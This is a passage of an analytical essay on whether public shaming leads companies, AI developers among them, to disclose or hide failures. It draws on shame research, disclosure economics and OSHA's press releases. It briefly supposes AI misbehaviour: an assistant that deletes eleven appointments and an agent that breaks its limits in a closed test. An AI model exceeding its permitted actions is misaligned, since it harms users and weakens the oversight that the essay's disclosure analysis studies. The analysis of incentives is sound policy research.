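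There is no good count of how many targets apologise, delete the post, go quiet or hold back the next time. There is slightly more evidence on whether apologising helps. *Apologies as signals for change*, a study of apologies made during the #MeToo movement, describes public figures' apologies to the general public as a neglected subject. It cites one recent set of studies in which people felt more empathy for an offender who had apologised publicly than for one who hadn't, and were more forgiving.

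The record of an offence can stay online after the offender has apologised. Online shame can follow a person everywhere and indefinitely, and can make even a minor or invented transgression life-changing, according to *COVID-19, online shaming, and health-care professionals*. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, Dawson, Williams and Wilson (2023) ran three experiments with 2,296 participants about an invented public figure whose racist tweets had resurfaced. Participants judged him less harshly if the tweets were seven years old rather than two, and if he had posted them at 16 rather than 28. This suggests that people make some allowance for an offence's age, at least when they judge it calmly in a survey.

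Participants' judgments depended on their politics. Liberals judged a public figure more harshly for tweets against Black people than for tweets against white people, while in the largest experiment conservatives did the reverse. Politics also affected how long ago the tweets seemed to have been posted.

### Two predictions for a criticised company

This research suggests two ways in which public criticism could lead a company to hide its next failure.

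The first is that criticism may take no account of how serious the failure was or who revealed it. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about. In the model of confession by Sznycer and colleagues, owning up costs C, the other side's anger, and brings benefits B, including credit for honesty. If critics give no credit and owning up does the company no other good, B is 0, and confession is the better choice only if

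−C > −pC

If a company expects the same backlash whether it discloses an incident or outsiders discover it, it has a reason to stay quiet unless discovery is certain. If small failures also draw as much anger as grave ones, the company has least reason to disclose near-misses, because outsiders are unlikely to discover them.

Individual critics in these experiments treated cases differently. Kamei's onlookers punished cheats far more than victims, Konishi's students were angrier about worse misdeeds, and Dawson's participants were more lenient about older offences. But when enough people punish, the target loses everything even for a lesser offence. A company that gets a week of hostile headlines whatever it does is in that position. None of these studies compared a crowd's reaction to a failure the target disclosed with its reaction to the same failure exposed by someone else, which would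 be the most useful experiment for this question.

The second prediction is about whether targets try to repair their reputations. Ashamed people tend to avoid the matter when their reputation seems beyond saving, and a permanent record with thousands of insults attached could easily make it seem so. There is evidence that time and apologies both soften audiences' judgement, but hiding depends on what the target believes, and the target mostly hears from the angriest people. A company might therefore give up on winning back the public too early and put its effort into keeping the next incident private.

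Both predictions rest on studies of individuals, most of whom had posted something offensive. Criticism of a company falls on many staff, some of whom may agree with it. The company's lawyers may advise against apologising in public, because a court could treat the apology as an admission. Its customers may care more about whether the product works than about what strangers say online. A company also cannot move to a new community as easily as an individual can, because it keeps the same regulators and many of the same customers.

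AI developers also face different critics from people who are shamed online. Reporters and researchers often follow the same few companies for years, so they can remember which ones came forward last time. According to Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, punishment deters best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and these critics fit that description better than an online crowd does. A developer whose agent misbehaves in a closed test can also still decide whether anyone finds out, whereas someone who publishes an offensive post has already made it public and can only decide how to respond.

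## Can a company feel shame?

The studies of shame and online shaming followed individuals. Their findings apply to an AI developer only if companies react to exposure much as people do, and a company has no feelings of its own.

In a newspaper review of a book that recommends shaming, the writer Astra Taylor (2015) objected that what the book calls shaming is only bad publicity. Taylor argued that companies "can't feel shame" and care only about the bottom line, so campaigners need consumers to boycott, workers to strike and regulators to make meaningful rules. Someone who agrees can still expect a criticised company to hide its next failure because bad publicity costs money, but can't use experiments on ashamed people to support that prediction.

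The opposing view is that people run companies, and people can feel ashamed of a group they belong to even when they did nothing wrong themselves. Psychologists call this group-based or vicarious shame. *Organizational Cultures of Guilt and Shame* (Antoine, 2022) goes further and treats guilt and shame as parts of an organisation's culture, which guides how members ought to feel and behave when someone breaks the rules.

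### Shame on behalf of a group

Some studies find that people who are ashamed of their group want to make amends, and others find that they want to hide. In *Defend or Repair?*, Gausel, Leach and colleagues (2012) suspected that researchers had been using the word "shame" for several different feelings. They approached ethnic Norwegians on trains and ferries and in public buildings, 206 in a first study and 173 in a second, and gave them an article about Norway's treatment of the Tater, an ethnic minority. The abuses included forced sterilisation until 1977. The government later admitted that documents confirming its actions had been destroyed.

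Participants then rated how ashamed, rejected (rebuffed, withdrawn, alone) and inferior they felt as Norwegians. They also rated how far Norway should make amends and whether Norwegians should make the story less prominent, which is a mild form of cover-up.

Those who thought the case revealed a moral failing in Norwegians tended to feel shame, while those who expected other nations to look down on Norway tended to feel rejected. The table shows the correlations between these two feelings and the two wishes, with the first study's figure listed first.

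| | Wanting Norway to make amends | Wanting to cover the matter up |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | .50 and .23 | −.03 and −.10 |
| Rejection | .06 and .07 | .31 and .29 |

Ashamed people wanted to make amends and did not want a cover-up any more than others did. People who felt rejected did want one more, but rejection accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and few participants wanted a cover-up at all (the averages were 2.4 and 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7). Inferiority, the feeling closest to the self-condemnation that causes hiding in Tangney's theory, predicted neither a wish to make amends nor a wish for a cover-up once the researchers controlled for the other feelings.

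Gausel and colleagues could not show that fear of condemnation causes the wish to cover up, because their attempt to raise that fear failed. They told participants that Norway's failure would get international publicity, which was the part of the design that most resembled naming and shaming. This did not increase their fear, perhaps because the matter already seemed public. In separate experiments with 85 and 112 people, Gausel, Vignoles and Leach did raise that fear by putting participants' own reputations at risk.

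In *Two Faces of Group-Based Shame*, Allpress, Brown and colleagues (2014) distinguish two kinds of shame. Image shame is distress that the group looks bad, and moral shame is distress that it has betrayed its values. Their example of image shame is a chief executive who tells a press conference that the company is ashamed of a pollution incident, blames a few negligent workers and leaves quickly.

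The participants were British people who read about British soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners. The first study had 147 students, the second had 252 more, and the third had 399 members of an online shopping scheme, 293 of whom answered again four weeks later. The second and third studies measured a hostile reaction made up of anger that people kept raising the matter, a wish to avoid it and a wish to cover it up. In the second, a one standard deviation increase in image shame was associated with a 0.20 standard deviation increase in this reaction, and the same increase in moral shame with a 0.32 decrease. In the third, image shame predicted a more hostile reaction four weeks later (0.18) and moral shame a less hostile one (−0.22), even after the researchers allowed for how hostile people were at the start. Guilt did not reliably predict the reaction.

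However, people who feel one kind of shame usually feel the other. In the third study, the correlations among the two kinds of shame and guilt ranged from .72 to .86. The opposite effects appear only when the analysis holds one kind of shame constant. If a newspaper story raised both kinds by the same amount, the effects four weeks later would almost cancel out (0.18 − 0.22 = −0.04).

Allpress and colleagues suspect that naming and shaming mostly raises image shame. They point to another team's experiments, in which a public reprimand made people feel more humiliated, angry and unfairly treated than a private one did, but changed their shame and guilt much less. An earlier study by Allpress, Barlow and colleagues, *Atoning for Colonial Injustices*, hints that a group worried about its image might apologize instead of hiding. It surveyed 181 people in Britain about colonial violence in Kenya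 and found that image shame went with support for an apology, and the deeper kind of shame with support for more substantial compensation.

### Employees of a company in disgrace

These participants were judging their countries, often for things that happened before they were born. Ray Friedman of Vanderbilt University and two colleagues in Taiwan, Shu-cheng Chi and Hsin-hsin Lo, studied a company's own staff. In the summer of 2009, Taiwanese media reported that fast-food chains, including McDonald's and KFC, were reusing old frying oil that might cause cancer. The researchers surveyed workers during the scandal.

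*When a company brings shame to workers, employees look for the exit* (Luce, 2019) describes a study of 203 workers, none of them managers. Workers who felt more shame were significantly more likely to want to leave. Those who identified most with their employer felt the most shame, which surprised Friedman, one of the three researchers, because such employees usually work harder for a company and care more about how it does. The researchers found the same pattern after an accounting scandal at a university.

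Guilt seems to have had a different effect. Vanderbilt University's *Shame versus guilt when your company misbehaves*, an earlier account covering more than 300 employees and managers, reports that those who felt guilty had more empathy for the customers and were more willing to help put things right. Luce's account of the published study gives results for shame but not for guilt, so this finding is less well supported.

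In *Vicarious Shame and Guilt* (2005), Lickel, Schmader and colleagues asked people to recall feeling ashamed or guilty about someone else's wrongdoing. People felt guilty, and wanted to repair the damage, when they dealt closely with the wrongdoer and thought they had some control over what happened. They felt ashamed when the event reflected on an identity they shared with the wrongdoer. This suggests that the engineer's teammates will tend to feel guilty about the deleted appointments, while a salesperson in another city will tend to feel ashamed.

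The Taiwanese workers had nothing left to hide, because the media had already reported the story. Wanting to leave is also different from wanting to conceal, and an employee who has left may find it easier to talk to a reporter. Friedman expects the same reaction in less shame-oriented cultures, such as the United States, but from a lower starting point. *The Role of Cultural Models of Self-Worth in Vicarious Experiences of Wrongdoing* tested a similar idea in three studies and found only partial support. In the first, people whose self-worth depended on reputation distanced themselves out of shame, but only when the wrongdoing was public. The other two gave less clear results.

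### Jacquet's case for shaming institutions

Taylor was reviewing *Is Shame Necessary?* by Jennifer Jacquet, then a professor of environmental studies at New York University. Jacquet wants campaigners to rely less on guilt and more on shame, aimed mainly at companies, industries and governments. In *Clone of Ten Minutes with Jennifer Jacquet on public shaming*, Jacquet told Frimston (2015) that guilt is the ideal regulator because people who feel it restrain themselves, but that it is probably the least adequate punishment. A company can't feel guilt. "Shame can scale and its target need not be human," according to a review quoted in *Is Shame Necessary in The Brooklyn Rail* (2015) on Jacquet's website.

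Jacquet also warns in *Shaming At Scale* that shaming, like antibiotics, loses its power through overuse, and sees the best case for it where no law or institution can punish the offender.

Jacquet and Taylor disagree less than they seem to. Public shaming requires only that a company lose something from exposure, which is what Taylor means by bad publicity. *Who's Sorry Now?*, a hostile review in the Washington Examiner, calls public shaming coercion rather than persuasion. Jacquet might accept that description for a company with no conscience to persuade.

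Shaming a corporation causes its staff some suffering, though it looks kinder than shaming a person because the corporation itself can't suffer. In a published study in Taiwan, the workers who cared most about their employer suffered most, but the study included nobody who ran a restaurant.

The bigger difficulty is that shaming may make a company less candid. If a company has no conscience, shaming can affect it only through its image, and in the Norwegian and British studies a threatened image was associated with wanting a cover-up. Only the staff can feel the other kind of shame, and criticism of a specific failure is more likely to prompt it than an attack on the brand. None of these studies tested this on a company, and Jacquet's argument is about changing what companies do, which can succeed even if they become more secretive.

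### From the engineer to the executives

Suppose the engineer discovers that the assistant has deleted the eleven appointments, and nobody else has noticed. Before the company can tell the public, she has to tell her manager, the manager has to pass it on, lawyers and communications staff will advise, and executives will decide.

Feelings probably matter most at the first step, when the engineer is alone with the mistake and mainly fears how the people she works with will react. Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, came across the effect of this fear in the early 1990s, while studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her finding that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where nurses rated their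 manager and unit more highly.

Edmondson's explanation is that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) illustrates this with a patient's choice between a unit with one drug error in every 500 patient days and one that reports ten times as many. The unit that reports more errors may well be safer.

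Eight units is a small sample, and the ratings alone can't rule out that nurses with well-liked managers simply made more mistakes. But the nurses' accounts fit Edmondson's explanation. According to Harvard Magazine, one nurse who had made an error in a punitive unit felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes, and a nurse who had made one trusted her colleagues not to make her feel worse. If the engineer works for a punitive manager and says nothing, the company isn't concealing the deletions, because it never learns of them. Its executives could truthfully tell a journalist that they knew of no incidents.

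Edmondson told the magazine that this is a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of an organisation's culture. So press criticism of a company probably reaches an engineer through her manager. One manager may respond to a week of hostile headlines by looking for someone to blame, while another may ask the team what else could go wrong. In a 2013 talk, Edmondson argued that leaders who ask for input make it easier to speak up and harder to stay silent.

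A manager who does hear about the deletions has worked closely with the engineer and could perhaps have prevented them. Under those conditions, Lickel's participants felt guilty and wanted to repair the damage. But the manager's own career is now at stake too, and an account can change on its way up. *Concerted Collusion* (Montgomery, 2022) describes this happening in the police after the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a crush at an English football ground that killed Liverpool supporters. Junior officers wrote free-flowing statements. Senior officers set up a group of mid-ranking colleagues, who removed material that reflected badly on the police without the writers' consent. Some junior officers later told television interviewers about their misgivings and their fear of retribution. Montgomery also cites research in which high-ranking people were less likely to object on principle, because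 they identified more with their organisation and judged its practices more kindly.

Calculation takes over from shame when the lawyers and communications staff get involved. The company pays them to estimate its liability and the press coverage, and they had no part in deleting the appointments, so they have less reason to feel ashamed. This is a guess from their job descriptions, since none of the studies of group shame looked at such advisers.

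Executives know their company's figures and can also feel shame. Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019), in *Tribalism can corrupt*, put people in a comparable position. In one study, 347 American supporters of the two main parties imagined that their party had chosen them to make decisions for it, and that they had evidence of tax fraud by one of its politicians. On a scale from 1 to 7, their support for public punishment was 4.77 if the media had already reported the fraud and 4.20 if nobody else knew. In the second case, they preferred to deal with the politician privately (5.03). In a later study of 936 people, participants given a position of responsibility again favoured public punishment more when the fraud was already public. Those without that responsibility showed no reliable difference.

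Responsibility did not make people more willing to tamper with the evidence. People who felt the party was part of who they were, as some founders may feel about their companies, were more willing, whether or not the fraud was public. But in another study, when the researchers asked about destroying documents, 69% of participants gave the lowest possible score.

Ashokkumar and colleagues attribute the preference for discretion to concern for the party's reputation, which an executive could weigh without feeling ashamed. An executive who handled the deleted appointments discreetly would reprimand the team, have the update fixed and tell nobody outside the company, without destroying any documents.

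## When does a firm gain by staying silent?

An executive who decides to keep the eleven deleted appointments quiet doesn't have to feel ashamed, or even protective of the company. Arithmetic can be enough. Disclosing the incident has a cost, D, which covers bad headlines, lost customers and lawsuits that quote the company's own announcement. Hiding it costs nothing unless outsiders find out. That happens with probability p, and then the company pays E, for the incident and the cover-up together. A company that cares only about cost will disclose if

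D < p × E

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than D ÷ E. The figures below are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| | D | E | Discloses only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Critics punish disclosure more | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Critics punish hiding more | 10 | 100 | 10% |

If the press becomes harsher about everything and doubles both D and E, the threshold stays at 25%. Critics also affect p, the chance of exposure. A company in the second row hides an incident if it puts p at 30%, but discloses it at 60%. A newspaper that covers honest announcements harshly could therefore still prompt more of them if it is also very good at finding leaks.

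In the confession model of Sznycer and colleagues, only the benefits of owning up could make it worthwhile. Here E can be larger than D, and that difference could also make owning up worthwhile.

The same company can disclose one incident and stay silent about another. If patients turn up for appointments that no longer exist, p might be 80%, and with E at 40 the company will disclose as long as D is below 32. If an agent breaks its limits in a closed test, p might be 5%, and with the same E the company will disclose only if D is below 2.

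Executives have to guess all three numbers. Fennis and Stroebe (2013) write in *Softening the Blow* that companies' estimates of whether they can keep bad news secret are notoriously unreliable. Executives may also overestimate D. ScienceBlog reports on psychological research which found that people exaggerate how much revealing something bad will hurt their reputation, and that this encourages secrecy. That research concerned individuals, but executives who make the same mistake will act as if D were 20 when it is really 10.

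### Not looking

A company can hide only what it knows, so it may prefer not to know. Suppose that a review of the assistant's logs costs 1 and finds an incident half the time. Fixing what it finds is worth 8 to the company. A rule obliges the company to disclose whatever it finds, at cost D. If the company doesn't look and there is an incident, outsiders discover it 20% of the time, and that costs the company 30. (This is less than the earlier E of 40, on the assumption that ignorance is a better excuse than a cover-up.)

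| Average cost | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The review | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosing, half the time | 5 | 10 |
| Gain from the fix, half the time | −4 | −4 |
| **Looking, in total** | **2** | **7** |
| **Not looking** (½ × 20% × 30) | **3** | **3** |

When D is 12, the company's costs are the same whether or not it reviews its logs. Above that, it stops reviewing them. These figures are illustrative, like the others, and different ones would change the threshold.

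Without the disclosure rule, and with D at 10, the company would do best to check its logs, fix the fault and say nothing. Hiding the incident would cost it 20% × 40 = 8, which is less than D, and its total average cost would be only 1. With the rule and D at 10, it still checks, and the public hears about the incident. With the rule and D at 20, it stops checking, and the hospital keeps a faulty assistant. So if the public reaction is harsh enough, a duty to disclose can worsen companies' conduct as well as their candour unless something also makes them check. Punishing ignorance more heavily would help, because even with D at 20 the company would check its logs if exposure after not checking cost it more than 70 instead of 30.

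### Why silence doesn't always look guilty

Economists have a classic argument that firms can't gain from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. For example, eleven developers might each have had a different number of incidents last year, from 0 to 10. Each can prove its number or say nothing, but none can lie.

Eleven developers have from 0 to 10 incidents, each a different number, and outsiders know the range but not who has which number. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average, 5. The developers with 0 to 4 incidents then publish, because outsiders would otherwise think them worse than they are. The silent developers now have 7.5 incidents on average, so those with 5, 6 and 7 publish too. The average among the last three is 9, so the developer with 8 publishes, and then the one with 9. Only the developer with 10 is still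 silent, and outsiders can infer its number.

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, describe a later version by Milgrom and John Roberts, in which outsiders can force a firm to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. Lyon and Maxwell also note two ways the result fails.

Some developers may not disclose their incidents if disclosure itself harms them. By publishing, the developer with 8 incidents lowers outsiders' estimate of its count only from 9 to 8. If a week of hostile headlines would harm it more than that improvement would help, it stays quiet, and so do the two developers with worse records. This harm is the same D as before, applied here to a whole industry.

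It can also fail if outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to reveal, a point that economists usually credit to Ronald Dye. If the example also includes eleven developers that keep no logs, a silent developer may be hiding a bad number or may have no number to publish. Suppose these eleven also had 5 incidents each on average. Developers whose logs show 0 to 5 incidents still publish, but those whose logs show 6 to 10 can now stay silent permanently. Outsiders who reason perfectly will assume that each silent developer had about 5.9 incidents, including the one that had 10.

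Outsiders usually can't tell which AI developers test and log their systems thoroughly, so the AI industry looks closer to this second case than to the classic one. In this case, developers that don't look for incidents help those that find and hide them, by making silence seem more innocent.

### When activists punish partial disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell modelled how activists affect a firm's decision to stay silent. They focus on greenwashing, which they define as publicising good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. They point out that activists are often harsher on a cleaner company that boasts than on a dirty one that makes no claims. BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, angered activists more than Exxon, which was vocally sceptical about climate change.

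In the model, a company has two projects. Each succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails. The manager has probability θ of learning how each project turned out, and then chooses what to publish to make investors value the company as highly as possible. The manager can leave things out but can't lie. If the company reports a success and doesn't account for the other project, an activist investigates. If the activist proves that the company knew of a failure, the activist runs a campaign that costs the company money. The activist never attacks a company for the failure itself or for saying nothing at all.

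This example puts invented figures into Lyon and Maxwell's equations for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. A success is worth 10, a failure is worth 0, and 80% of the company's projects succeed. The expected penalty for greenwashing is either 0 or 10, where 10 could be a 50% chance of a campaign that costs the company 20. The table shows the value investors put on the company after each kind of report, minus the expected penalty.

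| | Reports both | Reports only the success | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager learns 50% of outcomes, no penalty | 10 | **16.7** | 13.3 |
| Manager learns 50% of outcomes, penalty | 10 | 8 | **12.7** |
| Manager learns 90% of outcomes, no penalty | 10 | **12.9** | 5.7 |
| Manager learns 90% of outcomes, penalty | **10** | 8 | 5.7 |

Without a penalty, both companies greenwash by reporting only the success. The penalty leads the company that usually knows its own results to report everything. The company that often doesn't know its results goes silent, or "clams up" in Lyon and Maxwell's phrase, and the public learns less than it did when that company was greenwashing. Investors forgive the silence because the manager may well have heard nothing yet, and they still expect most of the company's projects to succeed.

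When the penalty is this large, a company with a mixed record goes silent if r is above 1 ÷ (2 − θ). The cut-off is 67% if the manager learns half the outcomes and 91% if they learn nine in ten. So activists silence companies that have good reputations and know little about their own failures. A company that everybody expects to fail has little to lose by admitting a failure and a lot to gain by proving a success, so pressure makes it disclose more.

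The model predicts trouble for an AI developer that people regard as careful but whose logs are patchy, if critics attack any safety claim that turns out to be incomplete. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish no safety claims. But that advice assumes, as the model does, that activists ignore silence. Critics of AI developers also attack companies that publish nothing, and if those attacks are harsh enough, silence is no longer the less damaging option.

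Lyon and Maxwell cite better evidence for their prediction that some companies will disclose more under pressure than for their prediction that others will disclose less. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space that their annual reports gave to environmental issues, though the extra space did not necessarily make the reports more candid. Companies in polluting industries also became more likely to disclose their carbon emissions when shareholders pressed them. The evidence that some companies disclose less comes mostly from interviews in which managers said they avoided publicising their good environmental work. Researchers writing for LSE (2016) name scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on whether companies disclose selectively.

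In the model, as θ approaches 100%, a company can no longer credibly blame its silence on ignorance, and companies with mixed records disclose everything, as in the classic result. Yet a company gains nothing by raising θ. A better monitoring system doesn't raise its initial value to investors, and after a failure the manager would rather not have the system, because it makes ignorance harder to claim. Lyon and Maxwell mention a study which found that many American companies avoided a standard environmental management system because they wanted to limit public access to what it would record. Their model leaves out the ordinary benefits of monitoring, such as catching faults early, which could be large for an AI developer.

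They conclude that governments have a reason to encourage or require such systems, because activists' threats work better on companies that know their own results. In an earlier working paper, Lyon and Maxwell (2006) argued that mandatory disclosure might work better than activists, but that the necessary penalties might be too large to be politically acceptable.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

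Lawbreakers face the same choice. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an offender who can report an offence and pay a fixed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. The offender reports if the fixed penalty is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. This condition is the same as the disclosure threshold, with a fine in place of bad publicity.

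They advise the authorities to set the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. If an offender has a 25% chance of being caught and the penalty is 40, the penalty for those who report should be 10. Anyone thinking of breaking the law then faces an expected penalty of 10 either way, so the law deters as much as it did before, but the authorities no longer have to spend money investigating the people who come forward.

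So the discount should be largest for the offences that are hardest to detect. If the chance of detection is 25%, the person who reports gets 75% off. If it is 5%, the penalty for reporting should be 2, which is 95% off. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small for this reason. They also suggest that some offenders underestimate the risk, don't realise they have broken a rule, or know that detection is unlikely in their own case.

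*Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who learn more about their chances of detection after the offence and only then decide whether to come forward. A developer is in that position after an incident in a closed test, when it finds out whether a customer noticed. If every reported incident earns the same reduction in penalty, the developer will tend to report the ones that were about to come out anyway.

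Too large a discount also weakens deterrence. If the authorities set the penalty for a reported offence at only 2 when the chance of detection was 25%, offenders would report, but the average penalty would fall from 10 to 2 and more people would commit the offence. Kaplow and Shavell's argument also covers accidents, because a firm decides how much to spend on preventing them. So a promise never to punish anyone who reports could make developers more candid and less careful. How much less careful depends on their other reasons to prevent incidents, such as the risk of losing customers after a failure.

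The authorities can instead raise the penalty for hiding an incident. Under the American law on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws work the same way. In the first table of this section, raising this penalty corresponds to moving from the second-highest threshold, 25%, to the lowest, 10%.

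This is hard to apply to naming and shaming because no one controls the penalties that come from press coverage. A regulator can publish a discount for self-reporting and keep to it. One journalist may treat a developer's announcement fairly, but can't promise that others will, or stop a plaintiff's lawyer from quoting it. A company can therefore get full credit from the regulator for reporting an incident and still face a D too high to make reporting worthwhile once the public hears of it.

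### Telling the bad news first

Researchers can test whether the public is more lenient towards a firm that discloses its own failure. They call it "stealing thunder" when a person or an organisation reveals damaging information before somebody else does. The first experiments used mock trials, in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if the defence brought up the incriminating evidence first. Later studies of companies compared a failure that the company disclosed with the same failure exposed by others, a comparison missing from the research on online shaming. They fill only part of that gap, because the participants were individual readers rather than a crowd.

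Fennis and Stroebe ran three such experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a news story about an invented drug company whose cholesterol pill caused headaches. Half read that the company had called a press conference to announce this, and half read that an outside agency had discovered it. Later the students could order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59% ordered it, compared with 13% of the others.

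The second experiment concerned a chemical spill into the Rhine, and the 71 students also read that the company had either a good or a troubled history. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, the troubled company scored 2.83 if it had revealed the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group had. For the company with a good history, who revealed the spill made no difference (2.77 and 2.78). The third experiment, about an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims, showed the same pattern, except that coming forward didn't raise the troubled company's score to that of the company with a good history.

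These results weaken the case that respected developers will lead the way in disclosing incidents. If a good reputation protects a company equally well whether it discloses or not, then E is no larger than D, and the company gains nothing by going first. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, well-regarded companies also go silent, but for a different reason. However, each group in the Dutch experiments had fewer than 40 students, who judged only one event, and a good reputation might not protect a company after repeated exposed failures.

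*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) describes an experiment with 273 Dutch participants that also varied the company's reputation. Among companies that came forward, those with a good reputation were trusted more and had more willing customers than those with a bad one. This is consistent with Fennis and Stroebe's finding that disreputable companies gain more by coming forward, since they can gain more and still end up behind. Coming forward also worked better than waiting for exposure when a product had caused harm, which is the situation of most AI developers after an incident.

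Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people trust speakers who go against their own interests, and assume a hidden fact is worse than a volunteered one. Coming forward may also make the story less interesting. In *Is old news no news?*, Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found that after a company had disclosed a crisis itself, participants paid less attention to later negative publicity, and the publicity did less harm to the company's reputation.

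What the company says matters too. In *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012), 137 Belgian adults read about fraud at an invented computer hardware company. The company did better by apologising than by only giving the facts if the public prosecutor had revealed the fraud, but the facts were enough if the company had revealed it itself. This is useful to a company whose lawyers won't let it apologise, though they may also object to publishing the facts.

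Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested what else a confession should include. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. In this and five similar experiments, people found the offender more trustworthy if the confession also explained why he was making it or how he had found the problem. The added explanation didn't make him seem more expert. All six experiments were about individuals, but a developer could easily do the same, for example by explaining that a weekly check of its logs had caught the deletions.

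The benefits of coming forward have limits. According to *Weathering the crisis* (2016), the tactic worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that it may not work equally well in every culture.

The larger difficulty is that the experiments on companies compare disclosure with exposure, which measures the gap between D and E, but a company is choosing between disclosure and a silence that may last. To find the threshold, we also need to know how people would have treated the company if they had heard nothing, and Fennis and Stroebe had no group of students who read no bad news. Suppose that 65% of such students would have ordered the health check. Then disclosure lowered the share ordering from the drug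 company by 6 percentage points and exposure lowered it by 52, and the company would do better to disclose if the chance of exposure was above about 12%. If 90% would have ordered it, the drops were 31 and 77 points, and the threshold is about 40%.

One older experiment that Fennis and Stroebe cite did include such a group. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician running for re-election from the politician himself, from a newspaper, or not at all. Those who learned of it from the politician liked him almost as much as those who had heard nothing, and were almost as willing to vote for him. If that held for companies, D would be close to zero and companies would benefit from coming forward even when exposure was unlikely. But this is a single study of a politician. Stock-market reactions to data breaches that companies tried to hide are another way to measure the gap, and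 they involve real money.

Companies often don't follow the advice to disclose a problem before others do. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of firms that disclose their own legal violations, notes that organisations tend to hesitate or stay silent because they fear the social and legal consequences of what a spokesperson says. In interviews cited by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, public relations staff also said that a company knows little early in a crisis and may have to correct whatever it announces. For example, if a developer reports four deleted appointments on Monday and eleven on Wednesday, it can look as though it tried to hide the other seven.

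## What happened to firms that were publicly named?

Regulators and campaigners have publicly named companies for decades, and some of them kept records good enough for researchers to see what the companies did next. The strongest evidence that naming works comes from American workplaces.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in more than half of US states, but it can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In May 2009 its head office told most regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from one inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The press releases described each violation and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, then OSHA's director, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

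In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) studied the effects of OSHA's press releases by comparing plants whose fines fell just above and just below a cutoff. Comparing all the firms that OSHA named with those it didn't would have been misleading, because OSHA named the worst offenders. But a plant with a $41,000 fine is probably much like a plant with a $39,000 fine, and OSHA issued far more press releases about plants just above the cutoff. Inspectors calculated fines by a set method that took no account of publicity, and companies didn't know the cutoff existed, so Johnson could treat which side a plant fell on as close to random.

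He looked mainly at the plant's neighbours, meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, because their managers were the people most likely to read the story. Johnson's online appendix gives the numbers behind his main result:

- Over the next three years, inspectors found about 2.3 violations per visit at the neighbours of plants just below the cutoff, and 0.40 fewer at the neighbours of plants just above it.
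- Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points.
- If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per visit. That is 73% of 2.3.

The improvement was about 36% when Johnson counted all workplaces within 10 kilometres, and 30% within 50 kilometres. He estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, but he counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and warned that this was probably a large underestimate. The comparison with inspections therefore depends heavily on how far the effect spreads.

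The 73% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a fifth to the disappearance of nearly all violations. The evidence that there was an effect is stronger. In the draft, Johnson found no change at made-up cutoffs or at nearby workplaces in other sectors. Before 2009, when only two regions used the $40,000 rule, compliance improved around that figure in those two regions and nowhere else.

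### What the firms feared

The press releases might have worked by reminding managers about inspectors. If so, managers should have concentrated on the rules that the press release mentioned. Johnson found that violations of those rules fell by 0.22 per visit, as did violations of all other rules. He takes this as evidence that managers were not learning OSHA's priorities. But the rules in the press release accounted for fewer violations to begin with, so their violations fell by about 25%, compared with 15% for the rest. Some managers may have been learning what inspectors look for.

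Johnson's other explanation is that employers feared pressure from their workers. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per visit at workplaces within 10 kilometres where unions were common, but made no difference where they were rare. He found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Workers who read that a nearby plant is dangerous can ask whether theirs is too, but they need some bargaining power to get it fixed. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways.

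Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it. Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head from 2009 to 2017, wrote that industry lawyers repeatedly told him their clients didn't care about the agency's low fines. According to the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, he added that "what terrifies them is being mentioned in a press release".

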